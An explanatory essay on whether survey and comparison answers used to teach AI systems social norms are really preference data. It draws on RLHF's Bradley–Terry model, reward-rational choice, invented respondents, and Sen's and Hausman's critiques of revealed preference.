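# If every answer is a choice, are norms measured only as preferences?

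## The dispute over how norms are measured

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values. Because "values" is hard to define, most of the field works with preferences instead and counts a system as aligned to the extent that it does what people prefer. Some researchers propose norm-based alignment, in which an AI system should comply with social norms, the shared standards of conduct for anyone in a given role, such as an assistant or a driver. But developers have to learn what the norms are, mostly by asking people, and anyone who answers a question chooses one answer over another. If choosing an answer reveals a preference, a system trained on such answers may be learning preferences after all.

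### How preference-based alignment works

The dominant technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model trained to predict text, which reproduces harmful and biased parts of its training text. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the process of correcting this into four steps. Human annotators rank several of the model's outputs by some criterion, such as how harmful they are. If several annotators ranked the same outputs, developers combine their rankings, perhaps by majority. They use the result to train a second model, the reward model, to score any output. Then they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. A related method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

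The third step, from comparisons to scores, rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *a* the output the annotator picked, *b* the one the annotator rejected, and *s_a* and *s_b* are the outputs' scores. If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. An output that scores 2 points higher than the other is picked about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the annotators' picks most probable.

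*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the usual goal of alignment as closing the gap between people's true preferences and the learned model of them. On that description, developers both collect annotators' preferences and try to satisfy them.

### What norm-based alignment proposes instead

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject that goal. A person's preferences change over time, conflict from one context to another, and are sometimes morally unacceptable, so an instruction to satisfy them leaves much behaviour undetermined and permits some that is wrong. They propose that an AI system serving one person should instead aim to meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant still has to learn what its user likes, but the ideal governs how it may help. For instance, the assistant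 leaves hard personal choices to the user and might refuse a request to harm somebody else.

For systems that affect many people, they propose standards negotiated by the people affected, with different standards for different uses. For example, an assistant should avoid harmful language, and a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. Part of the appeal is practical. A norm-following system has to learn a limited set of constraints instead of everyone's wishes, and people who could never agree on a ranking of all outcomes may still agree on some rules.

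Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training assistants to comply with human judgements about good assistance. This changes the target of training but leaves the instruments mostly unchanged. They think some existing methods already point that way, including RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness, which uses the same procedure of comparisons and scores.

### The objection and the reply

The measurement objection starts from that overlap in method. Written out, it runs as follows.

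1. Developers can align an AI system with a norm only if they can learn what the norm requires.
2. They can learn this only from people's answers, such as ratings, comparisons, survey replies and verdicts on cases.
3. Every answer is a choice, because the person gave it when another answer was open to them.
4. Every choice reveals a preference of the person who makes it.
5. So developers can learn norms only from preference data (from 2, 3 and 4).
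6. A system that learns from preference data is aligned with preferences.
7. Conclusion: norm-based alignment is preference-based alignment under another name.

The triviality reply is that anyone can describe any observable answer as a choice, including a witness's answer that the car was red. If that description made an answer a preference, factual reports would be preferences too, so the objection is not specific to norms.

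Nobody appears to have published the objection in full, though its parts have been published separately, often by critics of the views they describe. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) comes closest to the fourth premise. It reports that AI researchers have largely assumed, without considering alternatives, that one can infer an agent's values or goals from its behaviour. It also reports that most of the 94 alignment papers it reviews never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. This is good evidence that the field conflates the two. It is weaker evidence that anyone holds the objection, since a researcher can fail to separate norms from preferences without arguing that norms reduce to preferences.

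The OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, comes close to making this argument. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, it describes its method as aligning a model "to the stated preferences of a specific group of people", although the annotators were judging whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. That description states the argument's sixth premise in ordinary technical terms, but the paper isn't arguing against role-specific norms. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) does argue against them as a target, but for a different reason. Norms, like preferences, can leave no fact about which of two options is better. That problem would remain even if developers could identify norms without asking anybody.

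*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related objection to the "indiscriminate flexibility" of preference orderings, which can carry information about impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction or values without distinguishing between them. In its example, someone puts career before relationships, and the ranking looks the same whether ambition or outside pressure produced it. This objection is about lost information, while the triviality reply is about a bad inference, but both start from the observation that almost anything can be expressed as a preference.

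### Data, model and target

Much of the objection's force comes from the ambiguity of the word "preference". It can refer to the format of the data, the model that developers fit to the data, or the target of alignment, meaning what the finished system is supposed to satisfy or comply with.

As a data format, a preference is a record that one item ranked above another, and it need not involve anybody's wishes. Lambert describes preference datasets that developers build automatically. For mathematics, they mark a correct solution as "chosen" and an incorrect one as "rejected". For instruction-following, they might ask a model to describe the ocean in all lowercase, ask again without that constraint, and label the lowercase answer as preferred, using code to check the letters. Engineers call every row of such a dataset preference data, but no row records a person's preference, unless one counts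 the engineer who wrote the rule.

The fitted model also takes no account of where its data came from. The Bradley–Terry formula uses wins and losses to produce scores that predict further wins and losses, whether the winning output was the one an annotator enjoyed more or the one that broke fewer rules. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes current practice for treating all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. This is a problem for the measurement objection. A preference model's fit to some answers is no evidence that they express wants, because the model would have fitted the lowercase data as well.

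The target is separate from the format. A developer who trains on the ocean examples wants a system that follows formatting instructions, and would throw out any row in which the checking code had made a mistake. So the fifth step of the objection can be true of the format even if the objection's conclusion, which is about the target, is false. The sixth premise connects the two by saying that learning from preference data makes a system aligned with preferences. If "preference data" means only a format, the lowercase dataset is a counterexample to that premise. To keep the premise, a defender of the objection has to make the stronger claim that the answers people give about norms express what those people want.

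### One person, two answers

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a small hypothetical case that helps to test this. Users are asked whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The authors observe that adding up those answers may be sensible if the concern is people's immediate welfare, and much less so if the concern includes law and morality. An adapted version puts two questions to the same ten people:

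(A) Would you enjoy an assistant that reproduces copyrighted stories?

(B) May an assistant reproduce copyrighted stories?

All the answers in this table are invented.

| | B: yes, it may | B: no, it may not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes, I would enjoy it | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| A: no, I would not | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Six of the ten say yes to A and no to B. These answers are consistent because A is about their own enjoyment and B is about what an assistant is permitted to do, and a person can enjoy something they consider impermissible. If a developer used the majority answer to each question, training on A would produce an assistant that reproduces the stories and training on B would produce one that declines, even with the same people, yes-or-no format and fitting method. Whether taking the majority is the right way to combine answers about norms is a separate question.

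A defender of the objection can accept this and say that the six have two preferences, one for entertainment and one for assistants that respect copyright. Whether this works depends on what "preference" means. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that, mathematically, a preference is only an ordering of two options, and they list three things people take it to represent: a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for it, or a judgement in its favour all things considered. Elsewhere they distinguish all of these from a goodness-of-a-kind judgement, a judgement of how well something meets one stated standard, regardless of what the judge wants.

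Dana, an invented respondent, is one of the six. She likes the stories, which is what question A asks about. Her disposition to choose is separate from her liking, because most evenings she accepts the assistant's offer to continue a novel out of habit, even when she gets little pleasure from it. Her all-things-considered preference is how she ranks the options after weighing everything that matters to her. She thinks copyright lasts far too long and that wide access to fiction matters more than the losses to authors, so on balance she would rather assistants did reproduce the stories. She still answers no to B, because she takes B to ask whether the conduct meets the standard that binds assistants now, and she believes it does not.

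Dana's "no" is therefore neither a liking nor an all-things-considered preference, since in her case both point the other way. She did choose to say "no", and in a thin sense she may have preferred saying it to saying "yes". But preferring to give an answer is very different from preferring the state of affairs it describes. The strongest case for the objection concerns how far a formal model can connect the two by treating the answer as a near-best choice from a set of options.

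Dana is invented and may be unusual. Most people who say that an assistant is not allowed to do something presumably also don't want it to. When people's judgments about what is allowed match their preferences, their answers alone cannot show which of the two a dataset has captured. This makes the objection harder to dismiss than a single counterexample suggests.

### What the answers are evidence of

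Proponents of norm-based alignment accept much of the argument. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, existing feedback methods already align systems with the norms of a task or role, even though their makers describe this as alignment with preferences. Annotators typically judge whether an output is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they would enjoy as users. Even if those judgements are called preferences, they derive from those standards. "Preferences merely serve as data" from which a machine can learn an approximation of the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can therefore accept the first five steps of the objection and reject the sixth.

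Deciding whether to call the answers "preference data" settles very little, because the dispute is about what they are evidence of. A judge who picks the better of two attempts to spell a word produces comparisons in exactly the format that RLHF uses, and a model fitted to enough of them would learn something about spelling. It would also learn the judge's errors, which would count as errors because the target was the dictionary, not the judge.

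Human comparisons can serve different purposes, as shown by two teams that trained models on them in 2022. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgements to new cases from annotators who supply independent evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. The InstructGPT team used annotators in the first way. It wrote that it was "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers", and it screened prospective annotators partly by their agreement with the researchers' own judgements. A team at Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as treating their answers as evidence.

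This supports the concession but also limits it. If developers can aim the same procedure at either a standard or their own wishes, the procedure alone does not make a system learn preferences, which the objection requires it to do. It does not alone make a system learn norms either, and the claim that feedback training already "functions" that way seems too generous to InstructGPT, whose developers named a different target. Lambert also lists as an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. If many of them follow their own tastes, a dataset labeled "harmlessness" partly records what they like.

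There are infinitely many comparisons one could ask a person to make, so somebody has to select a few. Edelman and colleagues argue that selecting well already requires a theory of what values are. For example, to find out whether someone holds integrity as a value, one might ask whether they would choose honesty over kindness, or keep a promise under pressure. Only a person who already understands integrity would know to ask these questions. If Edelman and colleagues are right, measuring preferences depends on evaluative concepts at least as much as measuring norms depends on choices. But this would not show that the answers are anything other than preferences.

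Defenders of norm-based alignment should worry most about answers that are not evidence at all. Coyne writes that annotators can also act as representatives with some authority to decide. When asked "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?", they may be casting something like a vote, which gives developers a reason to act without showing that any claim is true. Similarly, answering "No, it may not" to Question B can either report an existing norm or vote for one. Dana was reporting a norm. If she had been voting, she would presumably have said yes, in line with her all-things-considered preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate the standards for AI systems as well as describe existing ones, so some of the answers that norm-based alignment needs will be votes. The objection is much harder to dismiss for those answers.

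## The case that every answer is a choice

The measurement objection needs a rule connecting answers to conduct to get from "she chose to say no" to "she wants the assistant to refuse". Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) built such a rule for robotics in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They wanted robots to learn from whatever people do around them, including demonstrating a task, pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off. Other researchers had devised separate methods for most of these. Jeon and colleagues described them all in the same way. The person picks, often implicitly, an approximately best option from a set, as judged by a reward function that the robot cannot observe. They call feedback of this kind a reward-rational choice.

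### Choice sets and groundings

To describe an answer as a choice, an analyst has to supply a choice set and a grounding. The choice set contains the options from which the person is taken to have chosen. Sometimes the person sees them all, as when comparing two outputs, and sometimes the analyst has to guess them. The grounding specifies what robot behavior each option stands for, which is necessary because the reward function scores only what the robot does. The sentence "Do not go over the water" has no score until somebody decides which of the robot's possible routes it refers to.

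With both in place, the probability that the person picks option *c* is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

*C* is the choice set, and *c′* runs through every option in it. The grounding *ψ* (psi) maps each option *c* to the conduct it stands for, *ψ(c)*, and the reward function *r* gives that conduct a number. If an option stands for several courses of conduct, *r* is their average reward. The number *e* is about 2.718. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

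The remaining symbol, *β* (beta), is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the person picks high-reward options. When *β* is zero, the person picks at random, and as it grows, they pick the best option more consistently. Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann distribution. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard model of human decisions in this field.

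The robot uses the formula in reverse. It starts with several candidate reward functions and becomes more confident in those that make the observed choice probable.

Jeon and colleagues derive this formula for human choices from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. It is the distribution that assumes nothing beyond how far a person's choices fall short of the best reward on average. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects that the formula still doesn't respect the limits of human reasoning, because a person who followed it perfectly would have to estimate every reward perfectly. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the formula instead as a rule for how artificial agents should choose. One of his central assumptions is that adding a third option never changes the relative odds of the first two. That assumption has no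 effect when there are only two options, so his derivation does not cover yes-or-no questions, for which the formula is a convenient convention.

### Comparisons, off switches and instructions

Comparisons are the easiest case. The annotator sees two courses of conduct and picks one, so the choice set is explicit and each option is already a course of conduct. If *β* is 1, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF.

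Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between pressing the button and doing nothing, even though nobody asked the person to compare anything. Pressing the button stands for whatever the robot had done so far, followed by standing still. Doing nothing stands for the robot finishing what it had planned. When someone presses the button, the robot learns that its plan probably had a lower reward than stopping.

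Jeon and colleagues also treat praise and punishment as choices. Experiments show that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so the paper interprets a punishment as a choice of the expected conduct over what the robot did, rather than as a low score. The robot may never have observed the conduct the person expected. This helps a defender of the measurement objection by showing how a single verdict of "that was wrong" can become a comparison.

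Instructions take more work. Suppose a robot beside a pond can stay still, walk around the water or wade through it, and its owner says "Do not go into the water". Staying still obeys that instruction, as does walking around. But an owner who wanted the robot to stay still would more likely have said "Stay where you are". With invented numbers, the formula captures this reasoning:

- If the owner gives walking around a reward of 2 and the other routes 0, "Do not go into the water" has an average reward of 1, because it permits two routes and one of them is worth 2. "Stay where you are" has a reward of 0. With *β* at 1, the owner says "Do not go into the water" 73% of the time.
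- If the owner gives staying still the reward of 2, "Stay where you are" has a reward of 2 and "Do not go into the water" still averages 1. The owner says "Do not go into the water" only 27% of the time.

A robot that began with no view about which owner it had would now put the chance that it should walk around at 73%, because the owner didn't give an instruction they could have given.

Other researchers have since adopted the framework widely. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) credits Jeon and colleagues with opening the way to learning from many kinds of feedback at once, and reports that overestimating *β* is especially harmful. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the same choice sets and groundings, including those for the off switch. But researchers can model feedback in other ways.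 *MAVRL* (2026) also learns from several kinds of feedback, but when it simulates a person stopping a robot, the chance of a stop depends on how much reward the robot has already lost, with no explicit choice between "off" and "do nothing".

The most serious criticism from inside the framework is that the analyst can get the choice set wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In their simulations on small grids, such mistakes often left the robot's later behaviour unchanged, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of what it should have.

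### Question B under two groundings

Question B asked whether an assistant may reproduce copyrighted stories. A defender of the objection can model it as follows. The choice set is "yes, it may" and "no, it may not". "Yes" stands for an assistant that reproduces the stories, and "no" for one that refuses. Suppose a respondent gives refusing a reward 2 points higher than reproducing, and *β* is 1. Then

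$$P(\text{"no"}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{0}} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} \approx 0.88$$

A respondent with the opposite reward function, 2 points in favour of reproducing, would say "no" with a probability of 0.12. So a "no" is evidence, by about 7.4 to 1, that the respondent wants assistants to refuse. This gives a precise meaning to the objection's fourth premise, that every choice reveals a preference, and the preference is about what the assistant does. The exact size of that preference is less meaningful because, as Pitis points out, choices reveal only the product of *β* and the reward scale. A careless person with a strong preference and a careful person with a weak one can therefore give the same answers at the same rates.

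This works well for a respondent who treats question B as a vote. It goes wrong for Dana, who would prefer that assistants reproduce the stories but answers "no" because she believes the current standard forbids it. The formula gives people who want the stories a 12% chance of saying "no", but it treats those answers as slips, while Dana's is deliberate. If the analyst asked her ten similar questions and treated the answers as independent evidence, the calculated odds that she wants refusal would rise to about 485 million to one, even though she doesn't want it. Lowering *β* would weaken this evidence, but any value above zero would still count her answers as evidence that she wants refusal.

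Suppose the analyst keeps the choice set and the formula but changes the grounding. "No" now stands for reporting that a shared rule forbids the conduct, and "yes" for reporting that the rule permits it. An accurate report has a reward of 2 and an inaccurate one 0. If Dana is certain that the rule forbids reproducing the stories, the probability that she says "no" is again 0.88. If she is only 75% sure, "no" has an expected reward of 1.5 and "yes" 0.5, and the probability falls to 0.73.

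The two groundings agree about some respondents and disagree about others. This table gives the probability of a "no" for four kinds of respondent, each certain of what they believe.

| What the respondent wants and believes | If "no" stands for refusing | If "no" stands for reporting a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Wants refusal, believes the rule forbids | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Wants the stories, believes the rule forbids (Dana) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
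| Wants refusal, believes the rule permits | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Wants the stories, believes the rule permits | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the right-hand column, the likelihood of the respondent's answer doesn't depend on what she wants the assistant to do. A "no" is evidence, by the same 7.4 to 1, that she believes a rule forbids the conduct. Her answer could still be an indirect clue to what she wants if the analyst already knew that people who believe in a prohibition usually also support it. But that wouldn't make it a statement of preference, just as a person's age isn't a musical preference even when it helps predict their taste in music.

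A defender might reply that Dana still has a preference in the right-hand column, for accurate reports. The witness who says the car was red may have the same preference, so this doesn't help the objection. The reply also doesn't fit Jeon and colleagues' definition, in which groundings lead to the robot's conduct, because an accurate report is not conduct of the robot. So the defender can either keep the definition and misread Dana, or extend it to cover reports and lose the conclusion that her answer shows what she wants from assistants.

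The formula cannot determine which grounding is right. The analyst chooses the grounding before any calculation, and the same "no" fits both equally well. An analyst who can also choose the reward function can fit almost any behaviour, and the triviality reply is based on this.

### Rules that people write themselves

Question B offers two answers, but the choice description is harder to apply when people write their own. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected about 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", without asking anyone to compare anything. Paid workers read one-sentence descriptions of 104,000 situations, taken from an advice column, two Reddit forums and a collection of short stories. They wrote one to five rules for each situation, as if explaining the basics of acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain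 an action and a judgement of it, and had to make sense without the original situation. The rules average only ten words, but about 260,000 are unique.

It is unclear what the worker who wrote about the blender was choosing from. The analyst could pair the rule with its reverse, "It is fine to run a blender at 5am", but that makes the task resemble question B and raises the same problem about grounding. Alternatively, the choice set could be all the rules that fit the situation. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues give four, including one against injuring people and one against stealing. A worker who wrote the rule about injuring people but not the one about stealing might care more about injuries, or might equally have thought of the punch first.

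A third possibility is to include every sentence the worker could have written, but then the number of ways to word each answer distorts the result. Pitis describes a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Because the formula treats each sentence as a separate option, the paraphrases together get about 91% of the probability. Similarly, if the analyst listed ten ways of calling the blender rude and only one way of calling it fine, with *β* at 1 and the same 2-point gap as before, a rule calling it rude would favor disapproval by only about 1.7 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1, even though neither the worker nor the rule had changed. One known remedy is to group sentences that mean the same thing, but someone has to judge which ones do.

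Grounding the rules in actions is no easier. A rule against running a blender at 5am could stand for every course of action in which a household robot leaves the blender off until later. The same method gives nothing useful for "It is OK to want to take revenge", which forbids no conduct and concerns a desire that a robot may not have. Another rule in the collection is that non-smokers shouldn't accept cigarettes from friends. An analyst could stretch it into a rule about what an assistant should advise, but the worker wasn't asked about assistants.

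Forbes and colleagues also had workers label the rules, and their instructions fit reading the labels as reports much better than reading them as wants. When labelling how good or bad an action is according to a rule, workers had to transcribe the rule's judgement and leave out their own. They could register disagreement separately, by estimating how many people would accept the judgement. A worker who likes early-morning smoothies could therefore correctly label the blender "bad". An analyst who took that label as a sign of what the worker wants would make the same mistake as with Dana.

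Developers can also use general statements without describing them as choices. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulate six kinds of feedback, including "descriptive feedback", which judges a whole class of situations and actions. They fit their reward model directly to the number attached to each description, as they do with ratings, and use the choice formula for comparisons and corrections. Their descriptions came from a known reward function, so the experiment does not test rules that people write. But it shows that a developer could give the blender rule a low number and train on it without deciding what else the worker might have written.

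An analyst can still describe a written rule as a choice by supplying a choice set and a grounding. But the more the analyst has to supply, the less the result shows about the worker.

### What the choice description is good for

Jeon and colleagues had good reasons to want a common description. One is that it lets a robot learn from what its owner didn't say, as in the pond example. The robot can also learn from how a person chooses to give feedback. If a user could have corrected the robot's movement but switched the robot off instead, that suggests the movement was beyond correcting.

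The framework also gives developers one way to combine different kinds of feedback, which is to multiply the probabilities of the separate choices, using a different *β* for each kind if necessary. If someone answers "no" to question B and later stops an assistant that is reproducing a story, and each choice favors the hypothesis that they want refusal by 7.4 to 1, the two together favor it by about 55 to 1. In tests on simulated grids, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations taught the robot most at the beginning, while comparisons were better for refining what it had learned.

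Both advantages depend on getting the choice set and grounding right. Forbes and colleagues told their workers not to write a rule and then its trivial inversion, so a missing inversion is evidence only that the workers followed instructions. Combining feedback also assumes that every answer depends on the same reward function and that the answers are otherwise independent. Suppose an analyst grounds the answers to both questions in the assistant's conduct and fits one reward function to the whole group of ten respondents. Eight of them said yes to question A, about enjoyment, and seven said no to question B. With *β* at 1, A alone gives a gap of about 1.4 points in favour of reproducing the stories, and B alone gives a gap of about 0.8 in favour of refusing. Together they give 11 answers for reproducing and 9 for refusing, a gap of only 0.2. The analyst might conclude that the group hardly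 cares whether the assistant reproduces the stories, even though its members had answered two different questions.

Jeon and colleagues believe their framework applies to many types of feedback, but write that it "won't apply to *all* types of feedback". They also don't use it to argue against norms. They say that designers of safety-critical systems such as autonomous cars might need to constrain in advance what those systems learn from users, and that combining many people's preferences ethically is an unsolved problem. The measurement objection combines their modelling tool with a further claim about what all answers really are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the tool itself outside narrow tasks. They deny that people are "noisily rational" in the way the formula assumes, and think reward learning is suitable only where people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale.

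### The practical objection

Even if this argument fails, a more modest objection to norm-based alignment is that norm data may be no more reliable than preference data. Developers will often ask the same annotators about both norms and preferences. Those annotators get tired, disagree with one another, and may answer differently when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning (a framing effect).

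This objection is about the quality of the answers, and it applies to factual questions too. Horter and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment about Linda, a fictional woman with a history of activism. Asked whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, most people pick the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Their answer is a mistake about probability, and it would be odd to interpret it as a preference about Linda's career.

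*Social Chemistry 101* provides some evidence that answers about norms vary with who gives them. Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers annotate each of 400 rules. Women and people in more urban areas tended to give higher estimates of how many others would agree with a rule. The differences were small, but the workers were estimating other people's agreement, so ideally their own characteristics wouldn't have mattered. The whole project relied on 137 workers, 89% of whom identified as white, and almost all had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America. A developer who ignored that limit could train a system on a small group's impression of a norm.

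The practical objection therefore weakens one possible argument for norm-based alignment, that asking people about rules avoids the problems of asking them what they want. It doesn't show that the two kinds of question are about the same thing. If Dana misremembers the rule, her answer is bad evidence about the rule, but it still isn't a statement of what she wants.

It also calls for different remedies. A developer can recruit a broader sample, test different wordings, or give doubtful answers less weight. Horter and colleagues tried giving doubtful answers less weight. They built training data in which an answer reflecting a cognitive bias was preferred to the correct answer three times out of four, and used a language model to estimate which choices were biased. Lowering *β* for those choices produced a model that picked the unbiased answer more often than one trained in the standard way.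 But they adjusted and tested their method using questions with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for question B. Developers can still ask half of their respondents "May an assistant reproduce copyrighted stories?" and the other half "Is an assistant forbidden to reproduce copyrighted stories?" If most people in both halves say yes, the wording is affecting the answers.

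## The reply that this description fits everything

A technician checks a hospital freezer and writes "−12 °C" in the log. She was hoping for −20 °C, because at −12 she has to call out an engineer. She could have written −20 anyway, so by the measurement objection's standard her entry is a choice. An analyst could model it as one by treating every number she could have entered as the choice set. But nobody concludes that the freezer's temperature is a preference, or that the technician wanted it to be −12.

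### The parity argument

The triviality reply generalises from cases like this. It replaces the norm in the measurement objection with a fact and keeps everything else the same.

1. The technician's entry is a choice, because she could have written another number.
2. If being a choice makes an answer preference data, her entry is preference data.
3. If learning from preference data aligns a system with preferences, a system trained on her log is aligned with her preferences.
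4. But a system trained on her log learns to predict the freezer's temperature, even on days when she would have liked a different one.
5. So the objection is wrong either about what makes an answer preference data or about what a system learns from such data.

Like the lowercase dataset, the log has at most the format of preference data. It isn't evidence of what temperature the technician wants.

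The same goes for photographs. Image classifiers learn from labels that people attach to pictures. A worker who is afraid of dogs still chooses "dog" over "cat" when she labels a picture of a dog, so the classifier learns what dogs look like regardless of her fear.

If the freezer log counted as preference data because the technician preferred to write the true number, the objection would be harmless. "Norm-based alignment is preference-based alignment" would be true in the same sense as "freezer monitoring is preference-based monitoring", and a developer could agree with both without changing anything.

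### A juror who hopes for an acquittal

A verdict is a harder case than a temperature reading because voting "guilty" helps to convict someone, whereas writing "−12" doesn't change the freezer's temperature.

Suppose a man is on trial for stealing insulin for his brother. Marta, one of the jurors, thinks the penalty is cruel and hopes he goes free, but she votes guilty. A camera recorded the theft, he has admitted it, and the judge has told the jurors to vote guilty if the prosecution has proved the charge beyond reasonable doubt.

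A juror votes "guilty" rather than "not guilty", although she hopes for an acquittal. Her vote is her judgment on whether the prosecution proved its case. The measurement objection treats choosing an answer as choosing among the things the answer affects or describes.

Marta's vote doesn't show that she preferred conviction, even all things considered, though she knew it would help to convict him. She could vote honestly and probably see him convicted, or break her oath and perhaps see him acquitted. Similarly, renting a flat near work doesn't show that someone favours high rent. If the judge threw the case out on a technicality, Marta would be relieved. A developer who used her vote to predict which outcomes please her would wrongly predict that conviction would please her, but one who wanted a system to judge whether evidence meets the legal standard could still use the vote.

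Other jurors do vote for the outcome they want. Juries sometimes acquit a defendant who plainly broke the law because they think the law is unjust. The word on the ballot doesn't show which kind of juror wrote it. Marta's case shows that a verdict need not express a preference about the outcome. That is enough to refute a claim about *every* choice, but it doesn't show that verdicts never express such a preference.

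| Answer | What it is about | What the person would like |
|---|---|---|
| The technician writes "−12 °C" | How cold the freezer is | A colder freezer |
| The worker labels a photograph "dog" | What the photograph shows | Fewer dogs |
| Marta votes "guilty" | Whether the prosecution proved the charge | An acquittal |
| Dana says "no, it may not" | Whether the current standard permits the conduct | Assistants that reproduce the stories |

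Dana fits the pattern because the example describes her that way. We can learn how many real respondents resemble her only by studying people, not from the parity argument.

### Sen on definitions that nobody can escape

Economists argued about this long before anyone trained a reward model. In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to rebuild the theory of consumer choice without mentioning anything unobservable, such as what people want. His approach became revealed preference theory, which holds that someone who picks *x* when *y* was available reveals that she prefers *x*, or at least likes it no less.

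In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) shows how easily this turns into a claim that people are selfish. The economist treats each choice as revealing a preference, and defines a person's utility as a number that is higher for whatever she prefers. She can then hardly avoid maximising her own utility unless her choices are inconsistent. Egoists, altruists and class-conscious militants all count as maximising their own utility, so the economist has learned nothing about which of them he is observing. Sen notes that the preacher Joseph Butler was already arguing against this move in the eighteenth century.

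*Instrumental Rationality versus Practical* (2016), drawing on Sen, finds the error in the phrase "her own goals". A person's goals are hers in the sense that she is the one choosing, but they need not be about her. Marta's verdict is hers in the same sense, and it is about the evidence.

Sen is attacking the idea that people always pursue their own interests, while a defender of the measurement objection can allow that people want many things for other people's sake. But the defender still claims that an answer about a norm shows what the respondent wants AI systems to do. A definition of "preference" can't establish that any more than it can establish that people are selfish.

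Psychological egoism, unlike the definition, could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the view that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. That rules out some behaviour, such as acting from duty alone. The measurement objection could also be made falsifiable, by restating it as the claim that people say an assistant "may not" do something only when they would rather it didn't. If true, this would be a discovery about people. But a defender would have to show it by studying respondents, and one sincere respondent like Dana would refute it.

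Sen also objects to using one ranking for too many purposes. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he says economists expect a person's single preference ordering to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, sum up her view of what should be done, and describe her actual choices. Someone with no use for the distinctions among these, he writes, "must be a bit of a fool". Questions A and B differ in a similar way, since one is about enjoyment and the other is about what an assistant may do. A developer who fits one reward function to both is using that function for something Sen thought no single ordering could do.

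### Why a choice reveals little without beliefs

Another criticism of revealed preference theory bears more directly on survey answers. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argues that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and economists should abandon it. He explains the main problem in a later chapter, *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, with an example from Shakespeare. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. She is alive, so he could have eloped with her. If choices defined preferences, Romeo would have preferred death to eloping with Juliet, but he chose death because he falsely believed she was dead.

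Hausman also imagines giving King Charles a device with two buttons, a blue one that keeps the United States in NATO and a red one that takes it out. Someone who knew which outcome Charles preferred couldn't predict which button he would press without knowing what he believed the buttons did. Which box someone ticks on a questionnaire similarly depends on what they think ticking it does. Dana ticks "no" because she takes herself to be reporting the current standard. With the same wishes, she would tick "yes" if she thought she was voting.

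This makes the objection's fourth premise, that every choice reveals a preference, look arbitrary. An analyst who knows a person's beliefs can infer her preferences from her choices, but an analyst who knows her preferences can equally infer her beliefs. Economists often assume that shoppers know what is on the shelf, then infer what the shoppers like. A researcher studying norms can assume that respondents want to answer accurately, then infer what they think the norm is. Anyone who insists that every answer is preference data should explain why it isn't belief data instead. The same reasoning would make preference-based alignment belief-based alignment under another name, and neither conclusion is sound.

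Treating answers as revealed preferences about assistants raises a further problem. As Hausman points out, if choices define preferences, people have no preferences between things they never choose between. Someone answering question B chooses between saying "yes" and "no", but the developer chooses whether the assistant reproduces stories or refuses. So a strict revealed-preference theorist could credit her only with a preference for saying "no". The theorist might instead ask what she *would* choose if the decision were hers, but nobody has observed that choice, and predicting it requires knowing her beliefs.

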